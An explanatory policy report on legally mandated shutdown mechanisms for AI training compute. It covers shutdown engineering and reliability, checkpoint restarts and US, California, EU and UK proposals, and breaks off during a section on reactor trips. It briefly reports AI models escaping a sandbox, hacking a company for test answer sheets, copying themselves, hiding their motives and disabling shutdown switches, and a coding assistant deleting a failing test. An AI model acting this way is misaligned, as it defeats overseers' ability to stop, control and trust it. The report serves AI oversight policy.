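# Mandated remote shutdown mechanisms for AI training compute

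## What a shutdown requirement consists of and how AI training runs work

A remote shutdown mechanism lets a person stop equipment by sending a command from somewhere else. Pipelines, rockets and chemical plants have had such mechanisms for decades, usually alongside automatic shutoffs and on-site stop buttons. The law requires remote shutdown mechanisms in several industries. Legislators have proposed similar requirements for artificial intelligence since at least 2024, including new bills in 2026. For instance, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026). Much of the equipment such a requirement would affect sits in data centers. The part of it that produces new models, rather than running finished ones, is called training compute.

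### Four things that people call an off-switch

The most familiar shutdown mechanism is the local emergency stop, the red button on a machine tool. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for such buttons, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the function work at all times and override the machine's other operations, and that the machine stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button. Resetting it must not restart the machine. Designers may either cut the power at once (category 0) or bring the machine to rest under power and then cut it (category 1). The stop must also create no new hazard, so that a machinist who merely suspects danger can press the button without first thinking through the consequences.

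An automatic trip needs no human action. Sensors measure a quantity such as pressure, and a controller shuts the process down when the reading passes a set limit. Engineers in the process industries call this arrangement a safety instrumented system.

The operator, who already runs the equipment, can stop it by remote command from a control room or a laptop in another city. Operators seldom lack the authority to stop their own machines, but the command can fail for technical reasons. The link may be down, an account may have lost its permissions, or the command may reach only some of the machines.

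An outside authority, such as a minister or regulator, that wants to remotely stop equipment it does not run must either hold a control of its own or order someone else to act. The legal power to order a stop is therefore different from the technical means to carry it out, and a statute can create the power without ensuring that the means exist. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given switch, and notes that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. An order sent to a company without that control would not stop the equipment. Conversely, a landlord may be able to cut the power to a hall full of chips but have no legal right to do so.

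Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials look for the least disruptive intervention that halts the incident. Officials ordering a shutdown from outside would therefore weigh the consequences before acting, whereas a machinist stops the machine first. This is sensible when the switch might cut power to a whole data center, but it is slow.

### The shutdown chain

Whoever starts it, a shutdown has to pass through the same steps, and a failure at any of them can defeat it.

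1. Detection: an instrument or a person notices that the process has become dangerous.
2. Decision: a controller or a human concludes that it should stop. An automatic trip only compares a number with a limit. An official may have to establish facts and consult colleagues first.
3. Command: the signal travels to the equipment.
4. Physical stop: the final element, meaning the part that physically halts the process, does its work. It may be a valve, a circuit breaker or a control rod.
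5. Confirmation: someone checks that the process has really stopped, preferably by a measurement that does not depend on the command channel.
6. Prevention of restart: the equipment stays stopped until a person with the right to do so releases it.

Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, insist on judging the whole signal path from sensor to actuator, because even a good controller can't protect anyone if the valve it operates is stuck. The questions that Feldgoise and colleagues put to policymakers cover most of the chain: where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. They omit restart, which ISO treats as part of the emergency stop itself, and this omission matters a good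 deal for AI training.

In the safe state, the equipment no longer endangers anyone, but part of it may have to stay on. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which may need to stay energized to grip a workpiece while everything else stops. A shutdown can be triggered by either the presence or the absence of a signal. A valve that needs hydraulic pressure to close leaves the plant without protection if the hydraulic supply is lost. Engineers call a valve fail-safe if pressure holds it open and a spring closes it, because the same loss then shuts the plant down. An ordinary remote command resembles the valve that needs pressure, since the equipment keeps running if the message never arrives. A dead-man's switch instead halts the equipment unless permission to continue keeps arriving.

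### How a training run works

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, the model predicts the next fragment of many texts, and software computes the size of the error (the "loss") and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model with about 375 billion weights whose main training phase took 450,000 steps. Running the finished model to answer questions is a separate activity, called inference, that can take place on other machines. Stopping a training run does not affect copies of earlier models already in use.

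The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips designed to do many multiplications in parallel. The K2 Team used Nvidia's H200, rated at 700 watts, with eight to a server, or node. Many nodes on a fast network make a cluster, and the building that supplies power and cooling is the data center. At the large end, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that an eight-building campus in Texas has the computing power of about 1.02 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, with 824 megawatts of electrical capacity for the computing equipment.

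A program called a job scheduler assigns nodes to each job, launches it and releases the nodes when it ends. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster where a model with 102 billion weights was trained in late 2025 on 60 nodes of eight chips each, with three more nodes in reserve. Lablup, which supplied the scheduler, configured it to allocate all 60 nodes or none, because a job missing some of its nodes deadlocks while setting up communication. During training, the chips work in lockstep and exchange results at every step, so one slow node delays the whole job and one failed chip can interrupt it.

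Failures are common enough that operators plan for them. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. To recover from failures, operators save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other data that the job needs to resume. On Lablup's cluster, the job saved a checkpoint roughly every 2.2 hours during the main phase. Each was about 1.3 terabytes, small enough to fit on a single hard drive. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, and a scheduled task copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, outside the cluster.

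Stopping a training run is easy in a narrow sense, and it often happens by accident. Keeping it stopped is harder, because operators have put a lot of work into making runs restart automatically. The K2 Team's tooling can submit a run, terminate it, or recover it by relaunching from the latest valid checkpoint. The team treats automatic restarts as routine. A separate program checks the loss every 30 minutes and, if it has risen sharply, rolls the run back and relaunches it, with no safeguard against resuming from the same checkpoint repeatedly. On Lablup's cluster, the automatic retry came a median of 11 minutes after a session ended, and loading the saved state took a median of 31 minutes more. If someone disabled one node and did nothing else, the job might be running on a spare within the hour, although only four of twelve retry sequences got training going again.

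In one of Lablup's mishaps, nobody renewed the software licenses for the chips after technicians replaced some hardware. The affected nodes could not rejoin the pool, so the scheduler could not assemble the 60 nodes the job needed, and the retries failed for hours. The lapsed licenses had accidentally prevented a restart by withholding permission. The incident also suggests that disabling a few nodes is enough to hold up a job in a tightly sized cluster. Here, any four of the 63 would do, until the operator reconfigured the job to run on fewer. Anyone who holds a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere can still resume the run on other hardware.

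Different companies may control different parts of a training operation. In the cluster described in Lablup's report, SK Telecom handled the cloud operations, Upstage the model, Lablup the scheduling software, Nvidia the hardware and VAST Data the storage. At Abilene, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Press reports from the construction period, quoted by M.G. Siegler, name Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as owners of the site, with Oracle leasing it for 15 years and leasing the computing power on to OpenAI. An official who wanted to halt a run there could approach the model's developer, the chips' owner or the site's owners, and each would have a different way to stop it.

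The chain also looks weak at its first step, measurement. A pressure sensor in a refinery measures the hazard, or something very close to it. The K2 Team's monitor reads only the training loss, which shows whether the run is numerically stable but not whether the resulting model would be dangerous.

### The arithmetic of a reliable stop

Engineers express the reliability of a shutdown function as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts rarely needed functions into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), an industry group's tutorial, gives the bands as follows.

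| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The faults that dominate the calculation are silent ones. A valve stuck open looks just like a healthy open valve until somebody tries to close it. Suppose such dangerous, undetected faults arise at a rate λ per hour, and that technicians run a proof test, a periodic check meant to reveal them, every T hours. Just after a test the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. It then grows roughly as λ times the hours elapsed and reaches λT just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that:

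PFD ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds while λT is small and repairs are quick. If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about one fault in 57 years, and tests are yearly (T = 8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.0088, or one failure in about 114 demands, which falls in SIL 2. The rate is realistic, since the 61508 Association uses 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a shutdown valve with its actuator and solenoid. Monthly testing would lower the PFD to 0.0007, in SIL 3, without new hardware.

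The other way to improve is to add a second channel, so that either one can stop the process. If the two failed independently, both would have to be faulty at once, and the average chance of that is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. Real channels share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew, perhaps a power supply. Engineers write β for the fraction of faults that disable both together, the common-cause failures. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives the usual approximation, in which PFD₁ is the figure for one channel:

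PFD ≈ (4/3) × PFD₁² + β × PFD₁

With β at 5%, the independent part contributes 0.0001 and the shared part 0.0004. The total, about 0.0005, falls within SIL 3, and four fifths of it comes from shared faults. A third identical channel with the same β would remove nearly all of the independent part but leave the shared part unchanged, so after the second channel, money is mostly better spent on making the channels different from each other.

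The result depends heavily on β, which engineers seem to have underestimated. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed a β of 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 5% in the handbook then in use. Its values for other equipment ranged from 11% to 20%, and the earlier values were too low for every type of equipment in the study. With a β of 12%, the PFD in the example rises to about 0.0012, which puts the system back in SIL 2. The 12% is an average, and the study found large differences between installations, some of which had no common-cause events at all for certain equipment.

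Proof tests do not find every fault. Technicians can confirm that a valve closes by stroking it and timing its movement, but they need a leak test to learn whether it seals. For one kind of emergency valve, the 61508 Association estimates that a timed stroke test finds 85% of dangerous faults. The rest stay hidden until an overhaul. If overhauls come every ten years, the PFD of the single valve in the example rises from 0.0088 to 0.021, which meets only SIL 1. The association also analyses a complete pressure-protection function with three sensors, duplicated controllers and two valves. The valves contribute about 80% of the total PFD and the controllers less than 1%. Allowing for imperfect tests lowers the function's risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

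### Proving it by tests

These calculations apply to hardware that wears out. A programming mistake is present in software from the day someone makes it, and it can pass every routine test and then surface in a real emergency. The SINTEF handbook counts such faults separately in the failure probability, and warns that manufacturers who leave them out claim reliability ten or more times better than experience supports. A remote command to a training cluster passes through a great deal of software that no failure-rate handbook covers, so its reliability has to be assessed by testing.

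The number of tests follows from a short calculation. A function that fails once in a thousand demands passes n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. To claim at least 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs that probability to fall to 5%, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700, and a claim of 99.99% takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real demands, and the system must stay the same throughout, so in principle testing has to start again after a significant software update. Regulators take this approach seriously. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, develops a statistical testing method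 for digital safety systems.

Stopping a full training cluster 3,000 times would be expensive, since the reloads alone would take about 65 days at the 31 minutes Lablup measured for each. An operator could instead run the tests on a few nodes, which would probably be enough for many faults. But Lablup's team encountered a storage problem on 60 nodes that had not appeared in trials on two to four, and it increased start-up time from minutes to more than eight hours. A shutdown command that works on four nodes may therefore still fail on a full cluster.

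### The price of false alarms

A shutdown function can also fail by acting when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. According to the SINTEF handbook, a safety system has two main functions, to stop production when it is unsafe and to keep it running when it is safe. A false stop reduces output, and restarting a process plant carries hazards of its own. People also tend to bypass a device that keeps tripping for no reason, which raises its probability of failure on demand (PFD) to 1.

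Most ways of making a stop more certain also make false stops more likely. A fail-safe design trips whenever it loses power or signal, and a second channel that can stop the process on its own adds another source of false alarms. Designers therefore use voting, in which a stop requires a set number of channels to call for it. The options compare as follows, assuming the same faults and yearly tests as before and a β of 5% (raised by half for three channels, as the 61508 Association does).

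| Arrangement | PFD | Level | What causes a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | One false signal |
| Either of two channels | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | One false signal, from either channel |
| Both of two channels | 0.018 | SIL 1 | Two false signals together |
| Any two of three channels | 0.00096 | SIL 3 (barely) | Two false signals together |

Requiring two channels to agree before a shutdown roughly doubles the chance that a needed stop fails, compared with relying on one. Similarly, requiring two officials to sign a shutdown order protects against a rash order but lets either official block a necessary one.

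For training alone, the designer of an AI shutdown rule could tolerate a fair number of false stops in exchange for a shutdown mechanism that works. On Lablup's cluster, an abnormal stop lost 0.98 hours of training on average and reloading took another half hour, so a false stop would have lost around 720 chip-hours across the 480 chips in use. If one job filled the Abilene campus and lost the same hour and a half, the loss would be 1.5 million H100-hours. That is a large loss, but a run of that size would already be stopping by accident many times a day. False stops would do more harm if the same switch also cut off inference, because customers would lose service, whereas a training run can resume from a checkpoint.

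## Laws and bills that would require AI systems to be stoppable

Attempts to require an off-switch for AI have mostly failed or stalled. The European Union has adopted a requirement that AI products in sensitive uses such as hiring be stoppable. In the United States, California's governor vetoed a 2024 state bill, and Congress has not passed any of the 2026 federal bills. In November, California's governor published plans for a new state law.

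| Measure | Who could stop the system | What must stop | How fast | Who checks the mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer, or the operator of the computing cluster | Training, and every copy the developer controls | "Promptly" | A private auditor, yearly, for developers only | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The developer, by its own choice or on a federal order | Inference, user access, or the whole "technology" | No deadline for the stop itself | Nobody until after an order | Introduced, not passed |
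| California recommendations | The developer, or the state if the developer refuses | The model | At once, in an emergency | Independent verifiers | No bill yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | One AI product in use | No time limit | Usually the provider | Adopted in 2024 |

Of these, only SB 1047 names training as something that must stop.

### SB 1047 and the cluster operators

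The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of such a model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controls them.

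Developers would have needed the capability to carry out a full shutdown before they began training. The requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so if a company had published its model's weights, a full shutdown would not have affected the copies that other people had downloaded.

SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that are connected by a fast data-center network and have a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the number format, and such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full capacity. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill would have required the cluster's operator to have policies for identifying the customer and the ability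 to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models".

With both duties in force, either the developer or the operator could have halted a training run on rented hardware. The two companies have different staff and partly different software, so their shutdown mechanisms would probably share fewer faults than two switches inside one company. A developer training on its own cluster would have had no second company able to halt the run.

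The bill was weaker on enforcement and testing. It did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours. Each developer would have written its own conditions for a shutdown, and no official could have ordered one directly, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. From 2026, a private auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, but the bill did not require a trial shutdown. The audit would not have covered cluster operators, whose duty was in a different section. An operator's first violation would have carried a fine of at most $50,000, which a cluster of 50,000 chips earns in half an hour at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

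*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticized the bill, and that opponents complained of "technically infeasible requirements". That complaint is hard to believe about the shutdown duty, because a developer would have had to stop only what it already controlled, and developers routinely stop and restart training runs. Even so, the idea dropped out of California policy for a while. Jackson notes that a June 2025 report by the state's expert advisers did not mention a kill switch.

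### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test of their hacking skills, its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answer sheets, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that one of the models, the unreleased GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

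Days later, on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The text Lieu's office posted (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a draft dated July 13, so most of the drafting evidently came before OpenAI's disclosure.

The Act would cover a company only if it meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, offer that system to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. According to TechTarget, the revenue condition would probably limit the Act to major developers and system builders. It is unclear whether "such technology" means the particular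 model or all of a company's large models together. If it means the particular model, every new flagship would be exempt until the January after its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. Presumably the drafters meant the combined revenue from all of a company's large models.

Some companies that could shut down an AI system fall outside the definition. These include cloud providers that only rent out chips, because they do not operate the AI system, and companies that publish their weights and sell no access, because they do not meet the hosting condition. The Act would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after. The Secretary would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so rules might close some of these gaps.

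**Required actions.** Covered companies would have to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model's responses, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are due after 180 days, so companies would have to comply before they had the government's advice.

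**Triggers.** The federal power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident". Outside of structured testing, that means any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
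- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred"; a credible risk of one is not enough. The Secretary acts through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then take action proportionate to the incident. It must also, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and monitoring data, notify operators and users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Read literally, "as soon as practicable" applies only to those three tasks, so the shutdown has no deadline of its own, except that the company cannot confirm a stop before making it.

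The best part of the bill is its confirmation clause. The Secretary would have to verify the company's report by audit, monitoring data, on-site inspection or other forensic review, which provides the independent confirmation that a shutdown chain needs. But the bill has no restart clause. It sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, and it does not forbid the company to load the preserved weights on other machines. Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators need them, but they are also what anyone would need to restart the model.

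**Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Either penalty requires prior notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its models, so even the lower maximum would exceed that revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year, or $55 million a day, could afford to defy an order for a while, but the Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General for a lawsuit.

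Under the bill, a minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is generous for an emergency device, because a company could find that its shutdown command did not work, take four weeks to fix it, and keep the model in service throughout. The bill does not require regular tests, so the company might well discover the defect only in an emergency.

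### Would the Act reach a model in training?

The Act probably does not clearly give officials the power to stop a training run. The argument that it does rests on the phrase "shut down such technology". The Act does not define shutting down, and an official could reasonably take it to mean ending every process that involves the system, including training. The Act's gentler measures include changing a system's "compute allocation", which also fits a training run. Once a company qualifies through the products it sells, its unreleased models may also count as covered technology.

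More of the Act's wording suggests that it does not cover training runs. It lists inference but not training, although SB 1047 had named training two years earlier. It calls the gentler measures a "deployment-corrections framework". It defines a covered system as one "developed" with more than $100 million of computing power, which suggests a finished product. In any case, a run would cross that threshold only partway through. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about two days on a campus the size of Abilene, and the run would not be covered during those two days. A new company that had not yet sold anything would stay outside the Act for the whole run, however large.

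In practice, the distinction is less clear because some training involves inference. In reinforcement learning, usually a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks, which requires running it, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. An order to stop all inference would therefore halt this stage but allow the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text, to continue. This is a sensible place to draw a line, since a model can do damage when it attempts tasks with real tools but not during the earlier stage. But nothing suggests that the drafters intended it, and they could make clear that orders can cover all training by adding "or training" to the list of actions.

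The bill also poorly fits the cases that motivated it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to the OpenAI incident and to an episode in which the Department of Commerce "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The OpenAI incident happened during a test, and the definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing. Lawyers could argue that it no longer counted as a test once the models left the controlled environment, since the Act's definition of red-teaming requires one. The Anthropic models fit even less well, because being dangerously good at hacking is not one of the four triggers. Unless the models had also done something that is, the Secretary could not have ordered them shut down, and Commerce would have had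 to use the export law again.

### The fight in Congress

Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass his bill in the session between the November election and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That figure shows broad approval of the principle, but it is little evidence of support for any particular trigger for a shutdown or any particular official to order it. The office also quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who argues that developers able to stop their agents will release them faster and win more customers.

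Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency stop. In September 2026 he sought unanimous consent to advance it, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (2026), which takes Paul's side. The Senate did not vote the bill down, and Kennedy can still seek support for it through the ordinary procedure.

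*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a wider Senate draft from the same month that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a release is easier than stopping a running system, because the equipment only has to stay as it is. The draft would also override state AI laws, which might include whatever California enacts next.

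### California tries again

On September 18, 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order imposes no requirements on developers, but it gave a state agency until November 16 to report on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to state law. One change would require the most advanced models to have a kill switch, and an independent organization would have to keep verifying that it works.

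The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down. This is a stronger requirement than documenting the capability, and it is closer to the proof tests used in the process industries than anything in the federal bill.

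It is unclear whether the state could halt a training run. The shutdown power concerns dangerous "models" and "systems". The recommendations call for independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", so verifiers would at least be present during a run. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to design more capable AI) and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. To make sure the shutdown power covers training, a legislator could borrow the definition from SB 1047.

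No verifiers have been officially certified yet. Newsom signed a law in September to certify them, but under his order the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. The verifiers' independence is also a concern. An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract might hesitate to report that the developer's shutdown took three hours instead of ten minutes. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, which can choose their auditors. The recommendations therefore suggest licensing auditors and having officials consider assigning them to companies.

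Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Lost Coast Outpost also reports that Anthropic welcomed the recommendations, at least those on the independent evaluation of models.

### Britain and the European Union

A British amendment proposed in 2026 dealt with shutting down data centers, whereas the American bills target AI models and the companies that sell them. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline quotes the argument that a country would "still" be overrun by superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a serious objection to a long national pause, but it has much less force against an emergency stop, which places little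 burden on a country while unused and might be wanted because something dangerous was running in Britain. Texas's SB 6 is a partial American counterpart to the amendment, requiring that new large electricity users can be cut off in a grid emergency. Some bills in Congress would put security functions in the chips themselves.

The EU AI Act has a narrower aim than the American proposals. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, to design them so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". The idea comes from machine safety, and the wording is nearly the same. The switch is a local emergency stop, and for most such uses the makers themselves assess whether the design complies. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026,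 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027.

Article 14 does not cover training, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. For general-purpose models, the kind that the largest training runs produce, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine providers that do not comply. This would keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it would not necessarily interrupt the provider's next training run.

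### Objections and replies

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that kill-switch bills leave it dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. Who may use it matters partly because the power could be abused. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so, and might find a pretext when the company has criticized the government or declined a contract. Under H.R. 9917, a single Secretary decides, and must consult Commerce and the intelligence director but does not need their agreement. The company's appeal goes first to the same Secretary, and a lack of response counts as a refusal.

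Supporters can answer that the government already has shutdown powers of a sort, as Anthropic's experience with the export law showed, and that the bill would add a report to Congress, require orders to be proportionate and provide for review by a named court. This seems right, but an open-ended order is still hard to defend. If each order expired after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it, the government could act just as quickly but would find it harder to keep a company shut for political reasons. California's plan to act only after a company has refused also offers some protection, but it would delay action while the state finds out whether the company is refusing.

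A switch can also attract attackers. If hospitals and utilities come to depend on a model, anyone who steals the means of turning it off can disrupt them all at once. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem that worries its supporters. They would rather lawmakers concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience.

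How much this matters depends on who controls the shutdown. Under H.R. 9917, officials would send an order rather than control the system directly, and the company's staff would carry it out, mostly with tools they already need to run the service. The added danger would therefore come mainly from forged orders and from any new shutdown channel a company builds to comply. Letting an agency send the stop signal directly would be faster, but the objection would then apply in full. A drawback of relying on companies is that the Act would still depend on their cooperation, as DW's article points out.

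The model may also interfere with a shutdown. Semafor notes that AI models have already copied themselves, hidden their motives and disabled a switch to avoid being turned off. H.R. 9917 makes such conduct a ground for a federal order, but the order helps only if it can still be carried out after the model has interfered. This is a reason to act early and to use a shutdown mechanism that does not depend on software the model can access. It is also a reason to cover training, because a model that has not yet left its developer's cluster has had fewer chances to copy itself elsewhere.

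Stopping a popular model would interrupt the work of everyone who relies on it. TechTarget advises companies to consider this possibility when they write contracts with AI suppliers. All the American proposals with a published text make some provision for it. SB 1047 would have made developers weigh disruption to critical infrastructure, and H.R. 9917 provides for notices to users and a possible switch to a backup or an earlier version. The backup matters more, because a notice may be little use if it arrives after the model has stopped. Stopping training would largely avoid this disruption. H.R. 9917 is clearest about the power to stop inference, which is the more disruptive of the two, and leaves the power to stop training in doubt.

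The triggers are also vague. A "loss-of-control scenario" requires only that a system pursue a goal nobody intended, even if it causes no injury or financial loss. Taken literally, that could include bad behavior that is not a national emergency, such as a coding assistant deleting a failing test in order to report success. The annual updates in H.R. 9917 would not fix this, because they cover the definitions of companies and systems but not the definition of an incident.

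Everybody could agree on whether the bill's precise trigger, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, had occurred, but by then it would be too late for the people harmed. AI regulators do not yet have a measure that is both exact and early, like a pressure reading in a refinery. Until they do, a workable compromise would be to let early, vague triggers justify only mild and temporary measures, such as a pause in training or a limit on one capability, and to reserve full shutdown for cases with stronger evidence. The bill's requirement of proportionate action suggests this approach but does not spell it out.

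In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues make the more practical criticism that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. They conclude that if a company did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts, and that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly. H.R. 9917 would partly address this problem by requiring companies to keep the means of stopping their models, but it would apply only to companies that sell access and would not require them to rehearse a shutdown.

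## Reactor trip systems in nuclear power plants

Nuclear power has well-developed shutdown systems. Every commercial reactor in the United States has a reactor trip system, which inserts neutron-absorbing control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within seconds. (Engineers also call a trip a "scram".) The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires these systems, makes operators test them on a schedule, and has published estimates of how often they would fail. They have failed, most notably at Browns Ferry in 1980 and at Salem in 1983, even though both plants had plenty of redundant equipment.

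### From sensor to control rod

*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), a report for the NRC, describes the trip system in Westinghouse reactors. Four sets of instruments, called channels, measure quantities such as the pressure and temperature of the cooling water. Each channel compares its reading with a limit. For most quantities, the reactor trips when two of the four readings exceed the limit, so one false reading cannot stop the plant, and the trip fails at this stage only if three channels fail. During startup, at very low power, a high neutron reading from either of two sensors is enough to trip the reactor, presumably because a false stop does little harm at that point.

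Each of two identical sets of logic, called trains, receives the signals from all the channels and opens its own circuit breaker. The breakers are in series on the line that powers the rod drives, so opening either one cuts the power. The drives then release 40 to 60 clusters of control rods, which fall into the core under their own weight.

Each breaker has two devices that can open it. The undervoltage coil holds the breaker closed while powered and releases it if power is lost, which makes the coil fail-safe. The shunt trip coil, by contrast, needs power to open the breaker.

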